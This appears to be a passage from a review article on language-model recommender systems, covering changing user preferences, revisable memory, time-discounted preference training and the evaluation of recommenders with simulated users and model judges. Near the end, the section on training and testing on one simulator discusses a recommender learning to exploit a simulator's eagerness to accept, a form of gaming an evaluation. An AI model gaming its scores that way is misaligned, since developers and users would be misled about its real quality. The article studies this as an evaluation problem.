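| Two details revealed late | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two changes of task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Revisions alone lowered scores by at most four points, and the score on the coding problems, of which there were only 50, went up. Changes of task lowered scores more. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 state the user's current goal after each turn in the mathematics conversations, it was right 96% of the time with two revisions but 82% with two changes of task. After changes of task, restating the whole current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries from 65 to 75, still below the 80 it scored when the request was complete from the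 start.

None of these tasks is a recommendation, and a changed number in a sum is more clear-cut than a changed taste. But correcting a film request from "under three hours" to "under two" is much like correcting "New York" to "Brooklyn". Current models will probably follow such a correction if the user states it plainly during the conversation, but a change that the user never states is much harder for them.

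### Asking the user

If stating the change helps so much, the system could ask the user about it, for instance by asking the parents whether they still want films suitable for children. It would then only need to detect that the old preference may have lapsed, without inferring the new one. But if most events change little, users would tire of being asked after every one, and neither benchmark tests whether a model asks at the right times.

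de Castro and colleagues tested a questioning system on recommendation, using electronics from Amazon. A simulated shopper had a product in mind and could describe it but not name it. A version that made one set of recommendations from a single request satisfied the shopper 37.6% of the time. A version that could ask for clarification reached 57.9%, and one that also had memory reached 66.5%.

These gains may come more from extra attempts than from good questions. The two conversational versions made their first recommendations at turn 1.16 and turn 1.02 on average, so they rarely asked anything before recommending. Unlike the one-shot version, they could try again after a refusal. The share of searches that found the exact target rose only slightly, from 50.7% to 51.6%. The shopper also wanted the same thing throughout, so the experiment is evidence that feedback helps a system find a fixed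 target, but it does not test whether questions reveal a change in preferences.

### Memory that can be revised

Asking a question is of little use if the system doesn't save the answer for later sessions. De Castro and colleagues store preferences as separate entries. A new entry on the same subject links back to the old one, and only the latest is active. In the family's case, "films suitable for children" would stay on record as a former preference, but the system would stop acting on it.

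The researchers tested memory between sessions with 30 synthetic users, who expressed preferences in one session and made a vague request in the next. A language model judged the recommendations better with memory in 57% of cases and better without it in 33%, even though the test did not include any change in preferences. The researchers warn that stored preferences can become misleading when tastes change, and they leave memory that adapts to such changes for future work.

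*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) reports similar benefits outside recommendation. Assistants that learned a user's preferences over several sessions completed more tasks and required less effort from the user, and a study with real people supported the finding. The paper states that it did not cover evolving preferences.

The linked entries make a revision easy to store, but something still has to trigger it. HorizonBench suggests that language models often fail to detect that a preference has changed, even when told to look for changes. Users could instead trigger the revision themselves by opening the notes and deleting a line. The model would then not have to infer the change, but neither Li and colleagues nor de Castro and colleagues tested this approach.

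### Giving old choices less weight

Training can also allow for change without knowing what caused it, by trusting recent choices more than old ones. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built this into DPO. Their non-stationary version, NS-DPO, multiplies each recorded comparison's contribution to the loss by a discount:

L = −sum over comparisons of γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(m)

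Here m is the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected outputs, t is the time of the choice, T is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A choice from the most recent step has a weight of 1, one from the step before has a weight of γ, then γ², and so on. When γ = 1, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose the family chooses between a gentle film and a frightening one every month for a year. For eight months they pick the gentle one, and for the last four, with the children gone, the frightening one. If the model sees nothing but these twelve choices, the loss is lowest when σ(m) equals the weighted share of choices that went each way:

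| γ | Weight of the first month | Total weight of all 12 choices | Latest choice's share of the total | Estimated chance that they now prefer the frightening film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 1 | 12 | 8% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 9.2 | 11% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 4.7 | 21% | 63% |
| 0.5 | under 0.001 | 2.0 | 50% | 94% |

Ordinary DPO still predicts that the parents want something gentle. With γ = 0.8 the model's estimate changes, and with γ = 0.5 it gives the new preference a probability close to 1. But at γ = 0.5, half of the total weight comes from one evening. If the parents had put on a horror film that evening for a visiting friend, the model would wrongly infer that their own preferences had changed.

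Son and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in several experiments, which looks timid in the table. Their data covered 100 time steps, though, and over that many steps the oldest choice ends up with a weight of about 0.006. The right discount depends on how long a step is and how fast preferences move. For a simplified kind of policy, they derive

γ = 1 − √(B / dT)

where B limits how far the true preferences can move in total, d is the number of features the model uses and T is the number of steps. More movement calls for a smaller γ. Nobody knows B for a particular family, so a developer would have to find γ by trial.

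The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and artificial changes in preferences. In one experiment, a reward model chose the preferred answers up to a certain time step, and a different reward model chose them afterwards. When the switch came late and most of the labels changed, NS-DPO's accuracy in predicting the new preferences was up to 20 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's. It matched DPO when nothing changed. In another experiment, opinions shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO predicted the final opinions more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference.

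A sliding window, which discards everything before a cut-off, is cruder but can also work. In a small synthetic test, it reached similar accuracy to NS-DPO, but more slowly. In one set of language-model experiments, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the time of the preference switch, which a developer would not know in advance.

All these changes affect the whole population at once, but a recommender's users change at different times, and most preferences don't change at all. Age alone is therefore a poor sign that a preference has lapsed. A discount applies to every old choice equally, so a wish for films without animal cruelty, expressed once eleven months ago, would fade along with the taste for cartoons.

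The nearest test on recommendation comes from Ouyang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes LLMs Effective Sequential Recommenders?* Their method, RecPO, adds a margin to S-DPO, the version of DPO that compares one chosen item with several negatives. The margin depends on a ratio, in which each item scores

s / √Δ

where s is the user's rating and Δ is how far the item lies from the moment of the recommendation. If a user gives both films five stars but watches one next and the other nine films later, the scores are 5 and 1.67, and training demands a margin three times as large as it would for two films watched equally soon.

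With Llama 3, RecPO picked the right item from 20 candidates more often than S-DPO on all five datasets, for example 34.5% against 29.0% on MovieLens and 57.7% against 47.0% on beer reviews. But the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of ratings, so timing may have contributed little. Although RecPO is described in terms of recency, its margin mostly trains the model to prefer what the user will choose soon over what they will choose later. It doesn't discount older choices the way NS-DPO does. The test included no dialogue and didn't single out users whose tastes had changed.

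*An Efficient LLM-based Evolutional Recommendation with Locate-Forget-Update Paradigm* (2025) describes a more selective approach. A small conventional recommender identifies a user's outdated interactions, and the system drops them before updating the language model. This could in principle keep the film without animal cruelty and drop the cartoons, if the small recommender can tell them apart.

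### Retraining without losing the past

A model that keeps training on new data tends to lose what it learned from old data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The simplest precaution is replay, which means mixing some old examples in with the new ones. *COPR* (2024) combines replay with a constraint that keeps the model close to the preferences it learned earlier.

It starts from a ranked set of outputs and turns the ranks into evenly spaced rewards. For three films these are 2/3, 0 and −2/3. It then works out how the best policy would divide its probability among the three, using the formula from the derivation of DPO with the previous model as the reference. If the previous model thought all three equally likely and β is 1, a family that ranks *Close Encounters* above *Planet of the Apes* above *Alien* gives this target:

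| Film | Reward | exp(reward) | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Close Encounters* | 2/3 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| *Planet of the Apes* | 0 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| *Alien* | −2/3 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

COPR trains the model towards these shares, which are fixed, so training can stop once the model matches them. By contrast, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs widens, so DPO can overfit when the same pairs are replayed. COPR stores a sample of examples, 5% in the main experiment, along with their targets. During training on the next set of preferences, a penalty grows whenever the model drifts further from the stored targets than it was at the start.

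The experiment trained Llama 7B on three tasks in turn: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarising Reddit posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. COPR had the best average score, 0.774 against 0.758 for DPO with replay. Without the constraint its score fell to 0.700. It came close to retraining on all the data at once, but it did not forget the least. Its forgetting score was 0.029, and DPO with replay had 0.024.

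Preserving the old preferences made sense in that experiment, because learning to summarise doesn't make a harmless answer out of date. But the family's preferences can go out of date. If the stored example gives *Alien* a target of 0.15 and the parents now love the film, COPR's penalty pulls the model back towards the preference it should drop. The model could still fit both preferences if something in the conversation, such as the children's absence, distinguished the two situations. Without such a cue, its score for the film has to fall somewhere between the old preference and the new one.

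In *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems*, Yoo, Li and colleagues (2025) raise a general objection to continual learning in recommendation, which is that a recommender has to predict what people will choose next, and remembering their past choices is useful only if it helps predict those choices. Their experiments use adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the main model frozen. One way to avoid forgetting is to freeze each old adapter, add a new one for each period, and sum them all.

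On musical instrument purchases split by date, training a new adapter from scratch for each period and summing them all scored 27% lower on NDCG@5 than updating a single adapter. When the researchers split the data by user instead, so that no one reappeared in a later period, it scored only 8% lower. This fits their view that old preferences interfere when the same people come back with new ones. However, when each new adapter started from the values of the previous one, their sum scored 1.6% higher than the single adapter. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from training each adapter from scratch, rather than from keeping the old ones.

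Their own method, PESO, keeps a single adapter and penalises it for moving away from its previous state. In a simplified analysis, with an ordinary squared penalty, the new value along each direction of change is a weighted average:

[s/(s + λ)] × (what the new data favour) + [λ/(s + λ)] × (previous value)

where s measures how strongly the new data bear on that direction and λ sets the penalty. With λ = 1, a direction with s = 9 moves 90% of the way to what the new data favour, and one with s = 0.1 moves only 9% of the way. A lasting preference that rarely comes up stays put, and one that recent choices contradict strongly changes. Age by itself doesn't matter, which makes this a better match for the problem than a uniform discount. Yoo and colleagues report that PESO beat both kinds of adapter on several real datasets.

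Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *RAIE*, measured both sides of the trade-off. They trained recommenders on the earliest half of the interactions in a dataset, updated them on the next 30%, and tested them on choices from the first period and from the final 20%. Their method, RAIE, groups behaviour into a few clusters of interests and gives each its own adapter, so that an update to one interest disturbs the others less. These are the Recall@10 scores on MovieLens for a recommender based on a language model:

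| Update | Choices from the first period | Choices from the final period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.239 | 0.036 |
| Newer choices only | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Newer choices with replay | 0.268 | 0.089 |
| RAIE | 0.277 | 0.094 |

Without an update, the model could barely predict users' recent choices. Training only on newer choices more than doubled its accuracy on recent choices but halved its accuracy on old ones. Replay, which trains on a mixture of old and new choices, restored the old accuracy without reducing accuracy on new choices, so including the old choices did no apparent harm on this dataset. RAIE, which also trains on a mixture of old and new data, improved accuracy slightly further.

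Much of this apparent adaptation to users' changing tastes may simply reflect the growing catalogue. The dataset had 4,784 films in the first period and 9,264 in the last, and a model can't recommend a film that wasn't in its training data.

### Memory or retraining?

Continual retraining is the only one of these remedies that researchers have tested on people's choices over time. They trained recommenders on earlier choices and measured how well updated versions predicted later ones. They have also tested asking questions and using memory in conversational recommendation, but with simulated users whose preferences stayed the same. They have not tested time-discounted DPO on recommendation.

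For a single family, memory has clear advantages over retraining. A new memory entry takes effect at once and affects nobody else, and the parents can reverse it if their youngest moves back home. Retraining would pool their twelve choices with those of millions of other people, and it might take months to change the family's recommendations.

But memory only stores conclusions that the model or the user has already reached. Retraining is the natural way to teach a model which conclusions to reach. For example, it could learn that parents who stop asking for children's films after a child leaves home may be ready for something else. Real conversations are poor training data for this because they rarely show when or why a preference changed. Li and colleagues point out that their generator could produce training histories in which the cause of every change is known, but they have so far used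 it only for testing.

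## How can anyone tell whether the system serves its users?

Most tests of conversational recommenders replay recorded dialogues and check whether the system recommends the same film as the crowdworker in the recording. These tests cost little money to run, and anyone can repeat them. But developers want to know whether users found a film they were glad to watch, and matching an old transcript may be poor evidence of that.

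### What a recorded dialogue cannot test

In the ReDial dataset, more than 80% of test cases have a single target item. Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, call this unrealistic, because people who ask for a recommendation rarely have one particular film in mind. A system can therefore be marked wrong for recommending a film the user would have loved. Some systems have also been marked correct for repeating films already under discussion.

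With only one target, few systems get the first recommendation right. Bernard and Balog suspect that this is why Recall@10 and even Recall@50 became standard, and they point out that nobody wants 50 suggestions in a chat. A system can raise its Recall@50 by moving the target from 60th place to 40th, which no user would notice.

The recorded user also can't react to what the system says. If the system asks whether the children scare easily, the transcript contains no answer unless the crowdworker happened to ask the same thing. The test moves on to the next recorded turn as though the system had spoken the crowdworker's line, so neither good nor irritating questions affect the system's score. Replay measures how well a system recommends in the middle of a conversation that someone else conducted.

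### When the model has already seen the test

Language models are trained on web pages, which may include the public datasets used to test them. In *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model on benchmark data to measure how much this could inflate its score.

They trained an adapter for the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna on a tenth of the film ratings in MovieLens-1M, including some from the test set. They then built the same recommender, BinLLM, on both the clean and the contaminated model, and repeated the process with Amazon books. The table gives each version's AUC, the chance that it scores an item the user liked above one the user did not (0.5 for guessing).

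| Test cases | MovieLens, clean | MovieLens, contaminated | Books, clean | Books, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and item both in the leaked data, as a pair | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| New pairs | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The model's scores on new pairs hardly changed, so most of the improvement came from memorizing the leaked ratings. If the model had learned something general about taste from those ratings, its scores on new pairs should have risen too.

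In one of the paper's examples, a user has watched the first two *Star Wars* films, and their recorded next choice is *Return of the Jedi*. The clean model recommends *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, while the contaminated one recommends *Return of the Jedi*. Zhang and colleagues present the second answer as memorisation, and it probably is, although many people would call it the better recommendation. Comparing seen and new pairs can distinguish memorisation from good judgement, but a single answer can't.

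Leaks can lower scores as well as raise them. When the researchers mixed the leaked ratings with six times as much data from other sources, such as news reading and location check-ins, some recommenders improved and others got worse. On Amazon books, BinLLM fell from 0.821 to 0.746, while PersonPrompt rose from 0.721 to 0.771, even though both ran on the same contaminated model. Comparing two training methods on one base model reduces the risk of an unfair result but doesn't eliminate it.

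We can't tell from this experiment how much real models have memorised. Zhang and colleagues argue that it gives a conservative estimate, because a small adapter has less capacity to memorise than a whole model. But they trained the adapter directly on the leaked data, whereas a benchmark makes up a minute share of a commercial model's pretraining data, so the larger model may not use its extra capacity to memorise MovieLens. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the mixed leak changed AUC by less than 2% in either direction.

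The experiment used viewing and purchase histories, so it doesn't show how much leakage affects dialogue tests. Leakage could also affect those tests, because ReDial has been public since 2018 and the Reddit conversations came from the open web. As a precaution, Zhang and colleagues suggest testing on conversations that took place after the model's release, but they did not try this.

### Asking people who used the systems

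Bernard and Balog compared the standard scores with the opinions of real users. They used 467 conversations between people and nine film recommenders from CRSArena-Dial, a public collection. Each user had reported being satisfied or frustrated.

The nine systems came from five designs. Four of the designs had two versions, one trained on or supplied with data from ReDial and the other with data from OpenDialKG. CRB-CRS picks a suitable reply from a collection of past replies and changes the film title. KBRD relies on a knowledge graph, while BARCOR and UniCRS rely on small language models. ChatCRS combines ChatGPT with a search for films whose descriptions resemble the conversation.

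The researchers tried several ways of scoring a conversation without asking the user. Here is an invented one with ten messages:

| Messages | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | the family asks for a film, the system asks about the children, the family answers |
| 4–5 | the system recommends *Alien*, the family refuses |
| 6–7 | the system recommends *Close Encounters*, the family accepts and asks for another |
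| 8–9 | the system recommends *Planet of the Apes*, the family accepts |
| 10 | the system says goodbye |

Success rate measures only whether the family accepted anything, so this conversation scores 1. The share of successful rounds is 2/3, because the family accepted two of the three recommendations. The third measure, which Bernard and Balog call reward-per-dialogue-length, divides the number of accepted recommendations by the number of turns. If each message counts as a turn, the score is 2/10 = 0.2. If the same two acceptances had taken 40 messages, the first two scores could have stayed the same, but the third would have dropped to 0.05. A system's score is the average over its conversations.

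To see which measure best matched users' opinions, the researchers ranked the systems by each one and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and 0 means the rankings agree on as many pairs of systems as they disagree on. Nine systems make 36 pairs. Bernard and Balog took the Recall@1 scores from earlier work, which covered only eight of the systems, or 28 pairs.

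| Measure | Tau with user satisfaction | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 0.07 | about 15 of 28 |
| Share of successful rounds | 0.32 | 22 of 36, with three ties |
| Success rate | 0.67 | about 30 of 36 |
| Accepted recommendations per turn | 0.78 | 32 of 36 |

A developer who chose between two of these systems by Recall@1 would have picked the one users preferred only about half the time. For example, the versions trained on OpenDialKG scored higher on Recall@1, but users preferred the ReDial version of every design except ChatCRS.

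Part of that mismatch may arise because the Recall@1 scores for the two versions probably came from different test sets, one of which may be easier. With only eight systems, a tau of 0.07 is also consistent with a moderate relationship. Still, Bernard and Balog cite earlier work on these conversations that found a negligible correlation between Recall@10 and satisfaction, which is further evidence against using recall as a stand-in for satisfaction.

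Three of the four pairs that the best measure got wrong involve CRB-CRS. Users accepted its recommendations fairly often, but only 8% were satisfied. Some said that its suggestions were relevant but that it was slow, stubborn or quick to misunderstand them, problems that a count of acceptances doesn't capture.

### How far to trust the better measure

The difference between 0.67 and 0.78 reflects about two pairs of systems, which is too few to conclude that counting turns is better than plain success rate. The researchers also picked the winning measure using the same nine systems on which they reported its tau. They repeated the comparison on the four most popular systems, where accepted recommendations per turn gave a perfect tau of 1, but four systems form only six pairs, all of which were among the original 36.

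The satisfaction ranking is uncertain near the bottom. Five of the nine systems satisfied between 2% and 10% of their users, with 42 to 61 conversations each. The lowest figure, for the OpenDialKG version of KBRD, represents one satisfied person in 59.

Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter language model, decided which messages accepted a recommendation, rather than a human labeller. In a check on 77 hand-labelled dialogues, only 61% of the acceptances it reported were real. The ranking of the systems might still be correct if the model made such mistakes equally often with each one. But if it tended to mistake politeness for acceptance, systems that received polite replies more often would look better than they were.

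Even with perfect labels, dividing by the number of turns lowers the score for every extra message. The system will score worse with a family that enjoys talking about old science fiction for half an hour before choosing a film than with one that takes the first suggestion just to end the conversation. Users also accept a suggestion before watching the film, so acceptance can overstate satisfaction, as the trailer ratings in INSPIRED showed.

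All nine systems recommend films in English, and even the best, built on a 2023 version of ChatGPT, satisfied only 52% of its users. Success rate and acceptances may be good at distinguishing systems that work from those that barely work, but when every system can hold a sensible conversation and suggest plausible films, users' opinions may depend on things these measures don't capture.

### Replacing the user with a program

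Real conversations take time and money to collect, so Bernard and Balog also tested whether simulated users could replace real ones. One of their simulators is agenda-based, meaning it keeps a list of things to say and follows rules about when to say them. The other is a language model that first decides whether to continue the conversation and then writes the next message.

Both simulators received a goal, such as finding a 2016 film with Nicole Kidman and learning its plot, director and rating. Several films could satisfy such a goal, so the simulated user was not looking for one hidden answer. Each simulator held 200 conversations with each system, except in one pairing that crashed. The last three columns show accepted recommendations per turn.

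| System and data | Satisfied real users | Real users | Language-model simulator | Agenda-based simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatCRS, OpenDialKG | 52% | 0.037 | 0.074 | – |
| ChatCRS, ReDial | 45% | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.121 |
| BARCOR, ReDial | 30% | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.126 |
| BARCOR, OpenDialKG | 15% | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.117 |
| UniCRS, ReDial | 10% | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.079 |
| KBRD, ReDial | 8% | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.084 |
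| CRB-CRS, ReDial | 8% | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.070 |
| UniCRS, OpenDialKG | 5% | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.091 |
| KBRD, OpenDialKG | 2% | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.298 |

The agenda-based simulator gave its highest score by far to the system that real users liked least, and its tau with user satisfaction was 0.143. The language-model simulator did better, with a tau of 0.366, and correctly ranked the two ChatCRS versions highest. But it ordered 11 of the 36 pairs wrongly, and roughly one random ranking in ten would have matched users' opinions at least as well. The language-model simulator's scores differed from those of real conversations by 0.015 on average, which is nearly as large as the average real score of 0.018.

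In Bernard and Balog's tests, the language-model simulator put the two versions of ChatCRS and of KBRD in the right order but reversed those of UniCRS and BARCOR. Two right out of four is no better than chance, which makes it doubtful that the simulator is, as they conclude, a viable way to compare versions of the same system.

Mistral NeMo ran both simulators and labelled the acceptances, so a stronger model might do both tasks better. The researchers say that people need to check results from simulated users.

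### Simulators that give away the answer

Earlier simulators had a more basic problem in how they set up and ended conversations. iEvaLM, a 2023 method that many later papers used, started from excerpts of recorded dialogues and gave the simulated user specific items to look for. The conversation ended when the system named one of them or ran out of turns.

A simulated user that is given the target item can easily reveal it. If the target is *Planet of the Apes* and the recommender asks what the user likes, the simulated user may mention astronauts and talking apes, or even the title. The recommender then gets credit for a correct recommendation just by reading the message. Zhu, Huang and Sang reported such leaks in 2024, both in the simulator's replies and in the recorded conversation excerpts. They later developed CSHI, which gives the simulated user a profile and keeps some of its preferences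 hidden until the system recommends something that matches them.

A simulated user's profile can also leak film titles into its responses. Nair, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, asked simulated users to name films. When the profile listed films the person had watched, almost all of the 100 responses they inspected repeated titles from the list. The copying stopped when they replaced each list with a short description, such as a liking for character-driven crime dramas. Entropy, which rises as the mentions spread over more titles, increased from 6.4 to 9.3, compared with 10.1 for real Amazon customers.

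Simulated users are also too easy to please. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation*, Yoon, He and colleagues (2024) asked 100 simulated people per film whether they had liked it, then compared the share who said yes with the film's average rating on MovieLens. When one of OpenAI's older models played people described only by a title and surname, they all said they had liked the well-known films. GPT-4's answers correlated weakly with real ratings, at 0.24 for well-known films. The correlation rose to 0.75 after the researchers made some of the simulated people moderately or extremely picky.

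That is a large gain from adding one phrase to the prompt, but it applies only to the simulated users as a group. A hundred simulated users can say yes in the right proportion even if none of them has consistent tastes. To stand in for the family, a simulator would have to reject *Alien* for the family's reasons and apply those reasons to the next film.

Nair and colleagues tried to correct such faults by having a language model rewrite the simulator's prompt until the simulator behaved like real customers. On the yes-or-no question about films, their method reached a correlation of 0.726 with real ratings, against 0.265 for GPT-4. But the model they started from, Llama 3.3, already scored 0.731 without the optimised prompt. The prompts in their examples also included the person's rating of the film. The optimised prompt for *Bodies Bodies Bodies* listed the rating as 3.43 out of 5 and defined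 liking a film as rating it 3.5 or higher, so a simulator could answer correctly by comparing the two numbers.

### What newer simulators improve

*UserSimCRS v2* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) is a toolkit that lets researchers run the same recommender against several kinds of simulated user. It adds language-model simulators, support for ReDial and INSPIRED, and explicit goals that keep a simulated user from stating unrelated preferences at random.

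A small demonstration shows that a recommender's ranking can depend on which simulator is used to test it, which a developer using only one simulator would miss. The researchers tested five recommenders, running 100 conversations for each pairing of recommender and simulator, and a language model rated user satisfaction from 1 to 5. When the simulators were set up from one dataset, a recommender called IAI MovieBot scored lowest with the agenda-based simulator, at 1.5, but highest with one of the language-model simulators, at 2.5.

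Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to make each simulated user more distinctive. Their program, RecUserSim, samples a profile that includes tastes, circumstances, habits and a way of speaking, and a language model removes contradictions, such as a taste for Sichuan food in someone who hates spice. At each turn, the simulated user rates the system's last message, picks one or more actions, and then writes a reply. It might reject a restaurant and clarify its preferences in the same message. If a recommendation unexpectedly appeals to it, it can add a new preference to its memory, so its tastes are not entirely fixed at the start.

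RecUserSim's ratings of how well recommenders chose their actions correlated at 0.98 or more across three language models. For its ratings of recommendation quality, the correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.87. Such agreement shows that the ratings are stable, but it would be just as high if all three models made the same mistakes.

The comparison with human ratings is more useful. Huawei used the simulator on two versions of a restaurant assistant, an early demo and the version it put online. Six people rated 100 conversations from each version by the same criteria.

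| Rated quality, out of 5 | Rater | Demo | Online version | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of action | RecUserSim on GPT-4o mini | 3.37 | 3.84 | 0.47 |
| | RecUserSim on GPT-4o | 3.30 | 3.96 | 0.66 |
| | People | 2.16 | 3.81 | 1.65 |
| Recommendations | RecUserSim on GPT-4o mini | 2.36 | 2.99 | 0.63 |
| | RecUserSim on GPT-4o | 2.04 | 2.59 | 0.55 |
| | People | 2.06 | 3.53 | 1.47 |

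RecUserSim correctly scored the online version above the demo, but the improvement it measured was less than half of what people saw. It scored the demo's choice of actions too high and the online version's recommendations too low. It may be accurate enough to identify a clearly better version, but it could easily miss a smaller improvement. The test also compared only one pair of versions, and the raters were judging conversations rather than looking for somewhere to eat.

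A developer who compares two recommenders in separate conversations faces a different difficulty. If one recommender asks about the children and the other suggests *Alien*, the two simulated families start talking about different things, and any later difference may come from the change in topic. *Towards Fast Domain Adaptation and Fine-Grained User Simulation* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator called AdaptSim that gives both recommenders the same conversation at every comparison. A language model picks the better of the two replies. The simulated user then answers each reply separately, which creates two conversations, and both recommenders continue each of them.

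This makes the comparison fairer, but the number of conversations doubles at every round. A full test of five rounds needs 31 comparisons for each opening request, and one of ten rounds needs 1,023. In practice the researchers limit the number of rounds and branches, so they may miss faults that appear late.

Li and colleagues also found that older simulators sometimes stopped acting as users and began recommending things themselves, or repeatedly asked the same question. AdaptSim made these mistakes less often in their examples. It can also imitate careless typing, such as "stack" instead of "steak", which led a recommender to suggest a snack bar. All the recommenders they tested did worse with messy messages, a weakness that tests with only polished messages would have missed.

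AdaptSim always selects the action with the highest estimated probability, and its developers warn that this may suppress abrupt changes of topic and contradictory updates to preferences. This limitation matters because such changes are when a recommender must detect that its estimate of the user's preferences is out of date. The developers also did not check whether real users would rank the recommenders in the same order as AdaptSim.

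### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use language models to score conversations with recommender systems, as well as to simulate the users. In *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via Large Language Models*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested how well this scoring works with a method called CoRE. A language model rates each conversation on 12 qualities, including coherence, novelty and the quality of the system's explanations. Four copies of a model then take the roles of a common user, a domain expert, a linguist and a specialist in human–computer interaction, and debate an overall score out of 100.

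Ten people rated 80 conversations on the same qualities. In this study tau compares rankings of individual conversations, not of systems:

| Score | Tau with people's overall ratings |
|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 0.13 |
| Average of 12 ratings by GPT-4o mini | 0.51 |
| Average of 12 ratings by Llama 3 70B | 0.51 |
| CoRE, after the debate | 0.54 |

A tau of 0.54 means that when two conversations differ in quality, CoRE and the human raters would agree on the better one about three times in four. Most of that agreement comes from having a language model read the conversation, since the debate raised tau by less than 0.03 over the best single model.

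The judges assessed some qualities much better than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with people and 0 is chance, GPT-4o mini scored about 0.7 for whether the language was natural and whether the system took the initiative, but 0.34 for the diversity of recommendations and 0.20 for their novelty. This matters because preference training can make recommendations less diverse, and such a judge might not detect this.

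When a language model acts as judge, its rating of one quality can also affect its ratings of others. Llama 3 8B ranked the four recommenders in nearly the same order on all 12 qualities, while human raters drew clearer distinctions. A fluent system could therefore get credit for relevant recommendations that it never made.

For AdaptSim, Li and colleagues showed three specialists GPT-4o's verdicts and asked whether they agreed. The specialists agreed with 91%, 75% and 60% of them on average. Those rates vary widely, and people who have already seen a verdict may be inclined to accept it. Asking the specialists to judge before seeing the verdicts would have been a stronger test.

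A further limit, which better models won't remove, is that the human raters in the CoRE study read conversations in which a program played the user. They could tell whether the system was coherent and whether its suggestions suited the stated request, but not whether the user enjoyed the film, because no real user had watched it. Even a judge that agreed with these raters perfectly would therefore assess only part of user satisfaction.

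### Training and testing on the same simulator

Errors in a simulator matter more when a developer has also used it for training. Write its score for a reply as

s = q + e

where q is how good the reply really is for the user and e is the simulator's error. Training makes high-scoring replies more common. Some score highly because they are good and others because the simulator overrates them, so training raises the average of both q and e. A test with the same simulator then counts the inflated error as improvement.

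Assume that q and e vary independently and follow normal distributions. If a developer selects replies by their score, the share of the measured gain that is real will be

var(q) / [var(q) + var(e)]

When the errors vary as much as the true quality, this is one half. A second simulator that took no part in training would give a more honest result, provided its errors were different. If ρ is the correlation between the two simulators' errors, and those errors are equally large, the second simulator will report this share of the first one's gain:

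[var(q) + ρ × var(e)] / [var(q) + var(e)]

For a system that gained 10 points on the simulator used in training, the results would be:

| Correlation between errors | Gain on the second simulator | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 1 (same as using one simulator twice) | 10 | 5 |

Different user simulators probably make correlated errors. Several language models accept recommendations too readily, so a recommender that learned to exploit this tendency in one simulator would probably succeed with another. Switching the simulator from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o, or giving the same model a new prompt, may change the errors very little.

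The tests of ECPO and of PPO on ReDial are somewhat circular because each partly measured what training had targeted. Both papers also reported more independent results, one using a comparison by human annotators and the other using the recorded target items, and those results deserve more weight.

Simulators can go through the same loop. In Nair and colleagues' work, Llama 3.3 played the users, suggested improvements to its own prompt and scored the outcome. People checked its scores for rejected recommendations, but on only ten responses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AdaptSim's prompt similarly improves only as far as a language model can detect faults in its conversations. If the model treats eager acceptance as normal, it is unlikely to correct it.

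### What a sound test would need

A developer could reduce the circularity by setting aside at least one simulator before training and using it only at the end. This simulator should run on a different family of models and draw its user profiles from different data. The developer should first check that it ranks a few existing recommenders as real users do, since the simulators in the 467-conversation study failed that check. If a version of the recommender does well on the training simulator and badly on the reserved one, it has probably learned the training simulator's quirks.

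Replayed dialogues are still useful, especially for finding faults in the retriever, but the conversations should date from after the model's release and the scoring should accept more than one answer. Bernard and Balog suggest using simulators to eliminate weak versions before people test the rest. This seems sensible when versions differ greatly, as Huawei's demo and its online assistant did. It is riskier when they differ only slightly, because an unreliable simulator may lead developers to discard the version that users would have preferred.

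The final comparison has to involve people who want a recommendation for themselves, each randomly assigned to one version of the system. It also needs far more people than most studies have had. The two versions of ChatCRS satisfied 52% and 45% of their users in about 50 conversations each, so the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of seven percentage points, a developer would need about 800 conversations for each version.

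Users should have a chance to give feedback twice, once when they choose a film and once after they have watched it. The first response shows whether they found the conversation pleasant and the suggestion persuasive, but only the second can show whether they liked the film or switched it off after 20 minutes. Users who don't respond the second time shouldn't be counted as satisfied, because some will have given up on both the film and the recommender.

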